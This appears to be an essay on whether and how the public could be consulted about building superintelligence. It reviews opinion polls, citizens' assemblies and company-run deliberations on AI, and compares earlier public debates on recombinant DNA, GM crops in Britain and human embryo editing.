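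Optimism about AI may not mean quite the same thing in China as in America. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University figures showing that over 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but under 45 per cent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The article argues that in a country where people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, enthusiasm and fear can look alike from outside. Someone who rushes to learn AI might be excited by it, or afraid of losing a job to someone who learned it first. Nobody has good data on what Chinese people think about building superintelligence.

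### What sponsors may do to results

Advocacy groups sponsored many of the surveys that mention superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, described its results as a "clear mandate" for caution. A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, the alternatives and the answers to put in the headline, as the institute did with its 64 and 5 per cent. But the institute also published the full report, so outsiders can regroup the answers, and it encouraged independent researchers to run more studies.

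Polls from sponsors with different interests have found that the public wants caution on AI, so campaigners did not invent that wish. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants to strengthen America's position in technology, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 per cent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

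This check works less well for the narrower question of whether to build superintelligence, because universities and news organisations have mostly asked about AI in general. A university could improve the evidence by asking a large random sample this question. It could offer the options "never", "only after proof of safety", "under strict regulation" and "as companies see fit" in random order, and publish every answer.

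### Why a poll is not deliberation

Even a perfect poll would record people's opinions before they have had much reason to think about the subject. In the Wisconsin survey, 37 per cent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong. Bryson Gillette's poll gave respondents a description and a list of arguments, which is more than most polls provide, but they couldn't ask an expert whether the description was accurate or hear why somebody else disagreed.

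Poll answers also have no real consequences, since pushing an imaginary button doesn't deprive anyone of a medicine or put anyone out of work. Some polls have mentioned the drawbacks of caution, and respondents still favoured it. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only two in ten voters chose rapid development when Fox News offered it as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. A harder question would be whether people would still wait if some of their relatives might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

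The polls are still useful. Pew's figures have been stable, which suggests that people's general unease about AI isn't a passing mood, and no small group can show what millions of people would accept. But polls can't show which opinions people would still hold after hearing a good argument against them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that researchers have done comparatively little work on how people revise their beliefs about the danger after hearing structured arguments and discussing them.

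## What organised citizen deliberations have found

Mini-publics are meant to supply what polls leave out. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, counts more than 1,000 worldwide. Several have been about AI, and most of those discussed rules for products. No organiser seems to have asked one whether anybody should build AGI or superintelligence, or whether companies should pause. The mini-publics on AI still show how ordinary people handle the subject, and how much their answers depend on the question organisers choose.

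### How a mini-public works

Organisers usually write to a random sample of the population asking who is willing to take part. They then hold a lottery among the volunteers, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal to use such groups, or mini-publics, for decisions about personal data, calls this lottery "sortition" and gives the usual group size as 30 to 200 people. Democracy Journal reports that NORC contacted 30,000 people for one American deliberative poll, and about 40 per cent said they would consider taking part. Selecting the final group took several months.

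The members then receive a briefing, which should cover the main arguments on each side. They discuss it in small groups and work out what they still want to know, while a facilitator tries to stop a few confident people from doing all the talking. Experts answer the members' questions in front of everybody, and then the groups meet again.

Assemblies and deliberative polls differ mainly in how they end. Members of an assembly vote on recommendations, while participants in a deliberative poll privately answer the original questionnaire again. Researchers often survey a control group that doesn't deliberate as well. If support for a ban on superintelligence rose from 40 to 55 per cent among participants, but news of an accident also raised it from 40 to 46 per cent in the control group, the deliberation would account for about 9 of the 15 points.

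An assembly can write its own answer, such as "build this only under a treaty", while participants in a deliberative poll have to choose from the questionnaire. A deliberative poll is better for measuring opinion because it usually involves more people. About 30 per cent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but a random sample of 40 Americans would usually include anywhere from 7 to 17 people who hold that view. A vote among 40 people is therefore a poor estimate of national opinion, though it can show which arguments they found convincing.

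### The Swiss assembly

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery among the 177 selected 40 for the assembly.

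On the first day the members heard a lecture on AI from Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, and talked to two members of the national parliament. On the second day they questioned more experts and identified eight groups of issues. They reduced these to five on the third day: the role of the state, education and access, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible practices. On the last day they drafted proposals, edited them on a large screen and settled disagreements by vote.

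The members' 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, long-term funding for AI research, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for human creations. None would ban or pause any kind of AI. In the more cautious preamble, the members said they did not want AI to make decisions in their place and asked for limits on AI systems' ability to decide autonomously.

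Losing control of AI had been a much bigger concern in the survey, where 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Yet no proposal deals with it directly. One possible reason is that the members were writing mainly for Swiss institutions, which can do little about a laboratory in California. Another is that the lecture and the talk with the politicians seem to have concentrated on how AI works, Swiss projects, regulation and digital sovereignty. Or the members may have heard the arguments and decided that other problems mattered more. An assembly on superintelligence would need to rule out the first two explanations before anyone could accept the third.

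An exit survey of 39 members found that their view of AI had, on average, become more favourable. The change was statistically significant, but the final report doesn't give its size. There was no control group, so events outside the deliberation could have caused some of the change. Still, the result gives little support to campaigners who expect people to turn against AI as they learn about it. It is weaker evidence about attitudes to superintelligence, since a person can come to like translation software and medical AI without wanting machines that outperform everyone.

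### Other assemblies and polls

The political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues held the first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States. Forty randomly selected adults met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang 2024) reports that the assembly discussed systems that use people's browsing histories, health records, faces and administrative data. Most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a violation of human or civil rights is a serious harm even if the system is "technically correct".

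By the end, nearly all the members felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and what it does. This is encouraging, although a test of their knowledge would have been better evidence than their own impressions. Explaining what AI does also takes much less knowledge than judging whether a method of controlling a superintelligence would work.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The lab recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a large change of opinion in Colorado could be distinguished from chance. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists its other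 work, including a poll on AI in schools and one in Taiwan on the integrity of information.

Not every event called an assembly is a mini-public. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists the assembly's recommendations, including that the British government should set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Its members would be chosen by lot, making it more representative than the stakeholder assembly.

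### Exercises with AI companies

Meta has worked with the Stanford lab on a series of Community Forums, which are deliberative polls held online. The first, in 2022, covered bullying in virtual reality and involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. A later one, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss the future of AI chatbots, with another 1,108 people as a control group. The generative AI forums covered questions such as how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and what data companies may keep.

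Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft backed the Stanford lab's November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if users had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary reports how many people changed their minds, which is the main thing a deliberative poll can measure.

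Anthropic's 2023 exercise went further, because researchers trained a model on the results. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on each other's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant material, which left 275 statements. Participants didn't discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was closer to an interactive survey than to a mini-public.

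The organisers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement would have scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also removes most of the statements that people disagree about.

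Multiplying the levels of support in different groups would be an interesting test of "strong public buy-in". If 90 per cent of a group of 708 people and 40 per cent of a group of 386 (the sizes of Anthropic's two groups) wanted to build superintelligence, overall support would be 72 per cent, but the score would be only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A ban would score at most 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Neither policy would pass, so the result would again depend on which was the default.

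About half the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on all nine social dimensions examined and about equally good at language and mathematics. That model was experimental, however, and Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution, with help from the model itself and a handful of outside experts.

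Landemore also describes a 2025 project in which an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. This was a consultation of customers, and its design left out anyone who refuses to use Claude.

In its 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views on the use of AI, but did not run a deliberation itself. It chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore advised the programme and thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

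*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether AI agents could deliberate for people. Its 746 participants helped divide an AI safety budget by joining a discussion, briefing an agent to join it for them, or telling a single AI model what they wanted. Most preferred to take part themselves. Briefing an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. Even in the direct discussion, however, the other four members were AI agents playing invented people, so no participant faced disagreement from another person.

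The team's simulations also show that procedure can easily affect a result. An agent moved the budget closer to its owner's preferences when the owner told it to write more or cooperate less, and agents that spoke later had more influence. In an earlier trial, agents representing simulated people wrote policies for governing groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that the team switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another. A simulated public debate on superintelligence would probably produce the same easy agreement if the agents only had to write well-meaning statements.

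### Could anyone answer "do not build this"?

| Exercise | Subject | Could participants answer "do not build this"? |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly | AI in Switzerland | In principle, since members chose their own issues, but nobody asked them |
| US public assembly | Risks, benefits and accountability of several kinds of AI system | Possibly for a particular use, such as face recognition |
| Colorado poll | A law on decision-making algorithms | No, only rules |
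| Meta's forums on generative AI | How chatbots should behave | No, only rules |
| Forum on AI agents | How people should use agents and where they are most valuable | No, though participants could oppose risky uses |
| Anthropic's exercise | Principles for a chatbot | No, only rules |
| OpenAI's programme | Ways of collecting public views | No, it funded methods |
| Google DeepMind's experiment | Dividing a safety budget | No, the shares had to total 100 per cent |

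The scope of the exercises was enough to exclude the question of whether to build superintelligence, without any censorship. Anthropic's participants knew that the result would be rules for training a chatbot, and the organisers removed suggestions that such training couldn't carry out, for example that the AI should report illegal activity. They would presumably also have removed a proposal that the company should not build more powerful models, because a chatbot can't follow it.

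When a product already exists, there is a good argument for asking the public only about rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains the nonprofit's partnership with the agents forum partly by pointing out that companies are already deploying agents, so decisions about the agents' limits are being made whether or not anyone consults the public. But nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so organisers can still ask whether it should be built.

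The AI Risk Inquiry, run by Project Save the World, came closest to answering the question directly. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* says that people would ideally pause AI development until developers could change the basic design of AI systems, but calls this "unrealistic" for practical and economic reasons. In the magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker remarks that even the most knowledgeable people who want to stop AI can't suggest a feasible way to do it. Another wants some means of prevention in place before AGI or superintelligence arrives. It is unclear how closely the group resembled any wider population, so this is weak evidence of what the public would decide.

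Participants in the inquiry thought a pause was desirable but dropped the idea because it seemed unlikely to happen. If every assembly rejected a pause because it expected the others to, none would recommend one, even if they all wanted it. Organisers could avoid this by asking participants to vote separately on whether people should build superintelligence, whether their country should stop if others agreed to, and whether it should stop alone.

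*Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes applying the Stanford method to AGI. Its case rests partly on an earlier survey about AI in general, in which about 38 to 40 per cent of people had no opinion or neither supported nor opposed AI development, even after receiving some information. Deliberation should make the most difference to these undecided people. The post also notes large differences by gender, education and income.

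Nobody knows what the members would decide. They might defer to the officials and experts who favour going ahead with more regulation, and the Swiss result is slight evidence that they would. But they would also learn that some of the most eminent scientists in the field want a prohibition, and that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe as high as 25 per cent.

A mini-public would also suit some parts of the decision better than others. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) thinks assemblies are exceptionally good at judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept, but badly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. For emergencies, Xiyue would have an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do, and later review whether they acted legitimately. Scientists’ estimates of the risk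 from superintelligence might differ by a factor of ten, so an assembly that set an acceptable level of risk would also have to say whether development could proceed when only some estimates fell below it.

### Who writes the briefing

The most common criticism of mini-publics is that their sponsors have too much control. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this their major weakness, because organisers choose the experts, the priorities and the pace. It adds that assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues they receive, and tend to treat them almost like mathematical problems. *From Clicks to Consensus*, however, cites research in which mini-publics deliberated well, overcame polarisation and were hard for elites to manipulate through framing. The two papers can both be right, because people may be quite good at resisting a slanted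 argument about a question without thinking to replace the question. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman make the related point that the design of citizen juries on AI ethics affects who can speak and what they can find out.

The Swiss assembly had a conflict of interest. EPFL helped to organise and fund it, an EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and its members proposed lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example of a recipient. They may have proposed this simply because they trusted universities, as 57 per cent of survey respondents did. The organisers' best defence is that members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But members could only report bias they noticed, and it would have been hard for them to tell if relevant experts had not been invited.

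The Stanford lab had academics and nonprofits check the briefing for its forum on AI agents, a real safeguard against false or one-sided material. But one reviewer, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the forum, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Reviewers with no part in the project might have been more willing to challenge its purpose.

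Organisers of a deliberation on superintelligence could invite people who want to build it and people who want to ban it to write the briefing together, with each side able to answer the other. Both sides might still leave out something important, such as the interests of future generations.

### Who takes part

Only about 2.5 per cent of the people who received the Swiss letter volunteered for the assembly. University graduates made up 44 per cent of survey respondents and 49 per cent of volunteers, while the share of people on the right fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The weighted lottery reduced the share of graduates to 37.5 per cent in the assembly, more than reversing their excess among volunteers, but raised the share of people on the right only to 8 per cent. It couldn't correct for the 90 per cent who ignored the survey. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them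 off.

The organisers mention balancing age, sex, education, politics and place of residence, but not attitudes to AI, which their questionnaire had also recorded. That would be a serious omission for an assembly on superintelligence, because the people most willing to spend two weekends on the subject may be those who are enthusiastic about it or frightened of it, and balancing age and education might not correct for this.

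Anthropic's organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without the screening had produced poor data. They thought this would not bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. That figure seems a better argument against the screening, as it implies that roughly two in five had not. A superintelligence would affect those people too, and a mini-public is meant to teach its members about the subject.

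### Who pays and who has to respond

Zhang wants American public bodies, such as the National Science Foundation, to fund assemblies on AI so that the assemblies are independent of companies. Company involvement affects which questions are asked, even if it doesn't corrupt the answers. The Stanford lab held an invitation-only symposium in July 2026 on topics including what drives people to adopt AI and what obstacles stand in their way. A company can reasonably ask about these things, but to ask about "adoption" is to assume that people ought to use the technology.

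James Fishkin, who directs the lab, argues that the agents forum builds trust and helps to align powerful tools with society's values. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* defends the earlier partnership with Meta on the grounds that ordinary people's ethical concerns could otherwise lose out to competition and profit. One advantage of working with companies is that they can change their products without waiting for a law. They can, at fairly little cost, require a user's approval before an agent spends money. But to act on "do not build superintelligence", several of them would have to give up the aim they were founded on or have since invested billions in. A company is therefore the wrong sponsor for that question, even if its motives are good.

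None of the exercises seems to have required anyone to act. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the agents forum's findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that the public confirmed the company's plans rather than changed them. The EPFL AI Center describes its assembly's proposals as a basis for further reflection, and Salathé hopes to extend the process to the whole of Switzerland. According to the Hoover Institution, two members of Congress joined about fifty people at a Stanford symposium on public attitudes to AI in December 2025, which shows some interest but not a commitment to act.

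Landemore wants a worldwide assembly that is independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect its agenda but also make it easier for companies and governments to ignore the result. Forty people chosen by lot shouldn't be able to bind a country on their own, since nobody elected them and a second group chosen the same way might reach a different verdict. A legislature could instead promise beforehand to debate the assembly's answer and vote on it by a fixed date, which would force elected members to state publicly whether they agreed.

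## Earlier technologies that were put to public debate

No organiser has yet asked an assembly whether anyone should build superintelligence, but scientists and governments have asked similar questions about other technologies while there was still time to stop. Three of the best-documented cases concern genes: experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain in 2003, and the editing of human embryos since 2015. In each case, some people wanted to discuss whether to go ahead at all, but the organisers did not always let them.

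### The Collingridge dilemma

Public debates about technology tend to come either too early or too late. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, in an account that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology in its early stages, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

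Suppose stopping a technology would cost $1 billion today and the cost doubles every year. Suppose also that the chance that somebody has discovered its worst effect starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year. After three years, stopping costs $8 billion, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that anyone knows of a reason to stop. After nine years, the chance is 90 per cent and the cost is $512 billion.

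Better research can't entirely remove early ignorance about a technology's effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that many of its effects appear only after people have deployed it widely and built other things around it. For example, nobody could have learned much about suburbs or traffic jams by studying the first car.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, to keep alternatives available, and to avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. Small steps help only if people can go back after a bad one. A company might argue that it is already taking small steps because each model is only somewhat better than the last,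 but nobody knows in advance which step would be the last reversible one.

Collingridge also described what makes a technology hard to steer, and most of it applies to AI. Competitors try to outdo each other at the same thing instead of looking for alternatives. Experts committed to a technology protect it from criticism. Projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure are expensive to abandon. This is as true of the largest data centres as of the nuclear power stations he studied. Genus and Stirling complain that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how people without power could influence it.

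They also point out that people can avoid some big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even when they know little about the technology in question. This is the best reason to study earlier debates about genetic technology.

### Recombinant DNA: Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and they did. About 150 molecular biologists then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume work under safety precautions, with stricter ones for experiments judged more dangerous.

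Biologists framed the question as how to deal with possible biological hazards, and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The organising committee, as listed by the National Academy of Sciences, included Paul Berg, David Baltimore and Sydney Brenner, who all worked in the field. A few lawyers and journalists attended, but in Evans's terms the debate was thin from the start.

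The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, because it is much easier to settle in a few days which experiments need an airlock than whether people should redesign living things. Researchers also made a real sacrifice during the moratorium by stopping promising work when no law required it. Still, most of the people who decided that the experiments could resume wanted to do them.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into official guidelines, announced on 23 June 1976 according to Singer (1977), *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard University's plan for a laboratory to do this research. According to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning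 abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only the more dangerous experiments, those requiring P3 or P4, the NIH's two strictest levels of physical containment. The council also voted to set up a review board. Supporters and opponents of the research both suggested who should sit on it, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) why he had rejected two of the suggestions. He thought a panel of supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the people who disagreed, and he expected it to be extremely hard to find any who had not already made up their minds.

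Sullivan instead chose residents from different parts of the city. They included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. Sheldon Krimsky, who had trained in philosophy, also served. None was a molecular biologist. The board could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, inspect laboratory plans, and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT.

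The board reported in December 1976, after about four months. It concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages of the experiments, according to *One city's concern*, a newspaper account from the following February. The board still recommended that research go ahead, under the NIH guidelines and some local rules. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days, but the council gave him only 30. In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council wrote the board's recommendations into law. *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the law excluded experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and set up a five-member committee to oversee the rest.

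This is good evidence that laypeople can handle a technical dispute when they have months, access to experts and the power to ask for documents, but weaker evidence that they can decide whether a technology should exist. The board could have said "no", which few of the AI deliberations allowed, but only to P3 research in one city and only on public health grounds. Someone who thought scientists should not combine species could not make that objection count. The members wrote in their report that the controversy raised philosophical questions beyond their task.

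Ten years and millions of experiments later, nobody had demonstrated any harm. The researchers of 1974 couldn't have known that, though people sometimes take it to mean their caution was unnecessary. The delay in Cambridge lasted about seven months and doesn't seem to have done much damage. Cambridge Day even credits the city's ordinance, the first of its kind in the country, with leading to the biotechnology boom in Kendall Square. Clear rules may well have reassured investors, although the district also had other attractions, such as being next to MIT.

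The board's reasoning would be much harder to defend for superintelligence. When nobody knows the risks or the benefits, it can be sensible to go ahead and watch what happens if the work stays in a sealed room, but not if humanity might be unable to recover from the first serious accident.

### Britain's "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Anyone in the country could join in, whereas Cambridge had asked a handful of people about one kind of laboratory. An independent steering board chaired by Malcolm Grant, an academic lawyer, ran the debate. Members of the public helped to choose the issues at workshops held beforehand, so experts did not fully control the framing. Separate reviews dealt with the science and the economics.

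According to the Open University, there were between 400 and 700 local meetings and about 37,000 feedback forms. Meeting organisers received a booklet and a videotape of farmers, scientists and consumers talking, which most people found dull and ignored. Because anyone could attend the meetings, the steering board also recruited ten "narrow-but-deep" groups from people with no significant involvement in the controversy. These groups met at the beginning of the debate and again at the end, after they had had time to look into the subject. A minister confirmed in the British Parliament that the forms, transcripts and group discussions would all go into the final report (Hansard, 2003).

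In the open debate, just over half of the active participants did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, according to the official findings reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*. Almost all the others wanted at least one new condition met first. The recruited groups, by contrast, were more cautious than hostile, and wanted further trials, firm regulation and benefits for society as well as for producers.

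A team of academic evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people straight after the debate. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* gives the result as 36 per cent opposed to GM, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent undecided. Self-selection could easily explain the gap between the survey and the debate's feedback forms. If opponents were twice as likely as everyone else to take part, they would make up 36 per cent of the population but 53 per cent of participants (72 out of every 136). The questions on the survey and the feedback forms differed slightly, so this calculation shows only how little bias would be needed to produce such a gap.

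The survey didn't find much public enthusiasm for GM food either. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85 per cent thought that too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. But 56 per cent also agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries. The open meetings accurately reflected people's worries but exaggerated how many had firmly made up their minds. Anyone who used public meetings to measure "buy-in" for superintelligence would risk the same mistake, and might overstate either support or opposition.

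Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that people became more opposed as they learned more, which was the finding that attracted most attention. The pattern among people who came to meetings could simply mean that committed opponents had read a lot. The recruited groups are better evidence. Their members grew more worried about the risks, but also readier to accept some benefits, such as new medicines. Members of the Swiss assembly on AI, by contrast, came to like AI more. Learning about a technology evidently has no fixed effect on support for it, so neither companies nor campaigners can assume that an informed public would take their side.

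Ministers promised to take the results seriously. In March 2004 they refused GM beet and GM oilseed rape, which had harmed wildlife in field trials, and approved a GM maize under conditions. The chemical company Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. Companies grew no GM crops commercially in Britain in the years that followed, so opponents got most of what they wanted.

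It isn't clear that the debate caused the government's decisions, which match the results of the wildlife trials crop by crop. The government would quite possibly have made the same decisions without the debate. It also decided on each crop separately, which made a general refusal of GM crops hard to act on. In FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), one of the evaluators said that such debates need careful design, more time and probably a little more money. "GM Nation?" shows that a public debate can include the option of refusing a technology, but it doesn't show that a refusal would bind anyone.

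### "Broad societal consensus" on genome editing

Scientists made public agreement an explicit condition for the medical use of gene editing in human embryos. Tools such as CRISPR can alter an embryo's DNA in ways that the resulting child passes on to later generations. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington. The organisers' statement, published as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it irresponsible to use the technique in patients "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence has almost the same structure.

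Baltimore chaired the organising committee and Berg was a member. Forty years earlier, they had limited discussion at Asilomar to safety. Ten of the twelve organisers were scientists or doctors. The other two were the philosopher Françoise Baylis and the lawyer and bioethicist Pilar Ossorio. The committee asked for a permanent international forum that would include social scientists, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public.

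The consensus condition lasted 14 months in the United States. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that regulators should permit clinical trials of germline editing for compelling medical reasons and under strict oversight. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, Baylis (2017) objected that the committee had dropped the requirement for consensus and changed the question for public discussion from whether anyone should edit embryos to whether to allow enhancement as well as the treatment of disease. Baylis suspected that the committee found consensus too daunting. The article also suggests prestige and a lucrative market as likely motives, but offers little evidence for either.

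Baylis admitted having no complete answer to what a societal consensus is or how to recognise one, but described some possible models. In a Navajo practice, people talk until they all agree or until the opponents no longer think their view worth pressing. Members of a women's peace camp believed they had consensus when nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing. By that standard, people could lift a ban on superintelligence while many still opposed lifting it, as long as the opponents had been heard. These methods suit communities whose members know each other and must go on living together. Among eight billion strangers, a rule that ends the argument when opponents give up would favour whoever could keep arguing longest.

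In November 2018, just before the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The summit's organisers called this irresponsible, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Its conditions included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and attention to societal effects, but not broad societal consensus. The organisers expected public acceptance to vary from place to place.

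Four of the 14 organisers in 2018 worked in law, ethics or politics, compared with two of 12 in 2015. Although more scholars from outside science helped write the 2018 statement, it gave society less of a veto over whether to go ahead. Their presence may have helped in other ways, but it didn't prevent that change.

An international commission followed in 2020. Its instructions covered the technical route to clinical use, "should society conclude" that such use was acceptable. *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing, called this mandate flawed from the start. The academies paid for a commission on the scientific questions, but in 2018 the summit's organisers were still calling for the forum they had wanted in 2015. This makes it harder to defend the mandate as a sensible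 division of labour between scientists and society.

The third summit, in London in 2023, was less permissive. According to the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", and public debate is important for deciding whether anyone should use it. The minimum conditions for using it were reasonable safety and effectiveness, legal approval, and rigorous oversight. Campaigners quoted by Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of genetic modification, were disappointed that the summit had hardly discussed the values at stake.

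One advantage of replacing "broad societal consensus" with legal approval is that anyone can check whether a parliament has passed a law, whereas in eight years nobody had worked out how to check for a consensus. The drawback is that approval by one permissive country would be enough, and an edited genome, like a superintelligence, would not stay within that country's borders.

A few organisers have tried to find out what an informed public would decide. Australia held a citizens' jury on genome editing in 2021. In Britain the following year, about twenty people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions debated whether the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious disease, and most voted yes. The British jury is more relevant to superintelligence than any of the deliberations on chatbots because it addressed whether to go ahead with a technology.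 But its members had an unusually strong interest in the benefits, so their vote does not show a societal consensus. A jury of cancer patients might favour superintelligence for the same reason.

Polls have not settled the debate over gene editing either, since supporters and opponents could each cite majorities in most of the countries surveyed. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease present at birth. An investor in embryo editing has publicised such figures. In the same survey, majorities in 16 of the countries considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, although nobody could develop the treatment without that research.

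For about a decade, Congress has attached a paragraph of about 100 words to each year's spending bill that prevents the drug regulator from considering any trial involving edited embryos. This paragraph has probably done more than all the summits to stop pregnancies with edited embryos in the United States. The sociologist of science Ben Hurlbut told Undark that it has "held a line" and so gained time for discussion, but that scientists are less and less interested in having that discussion.

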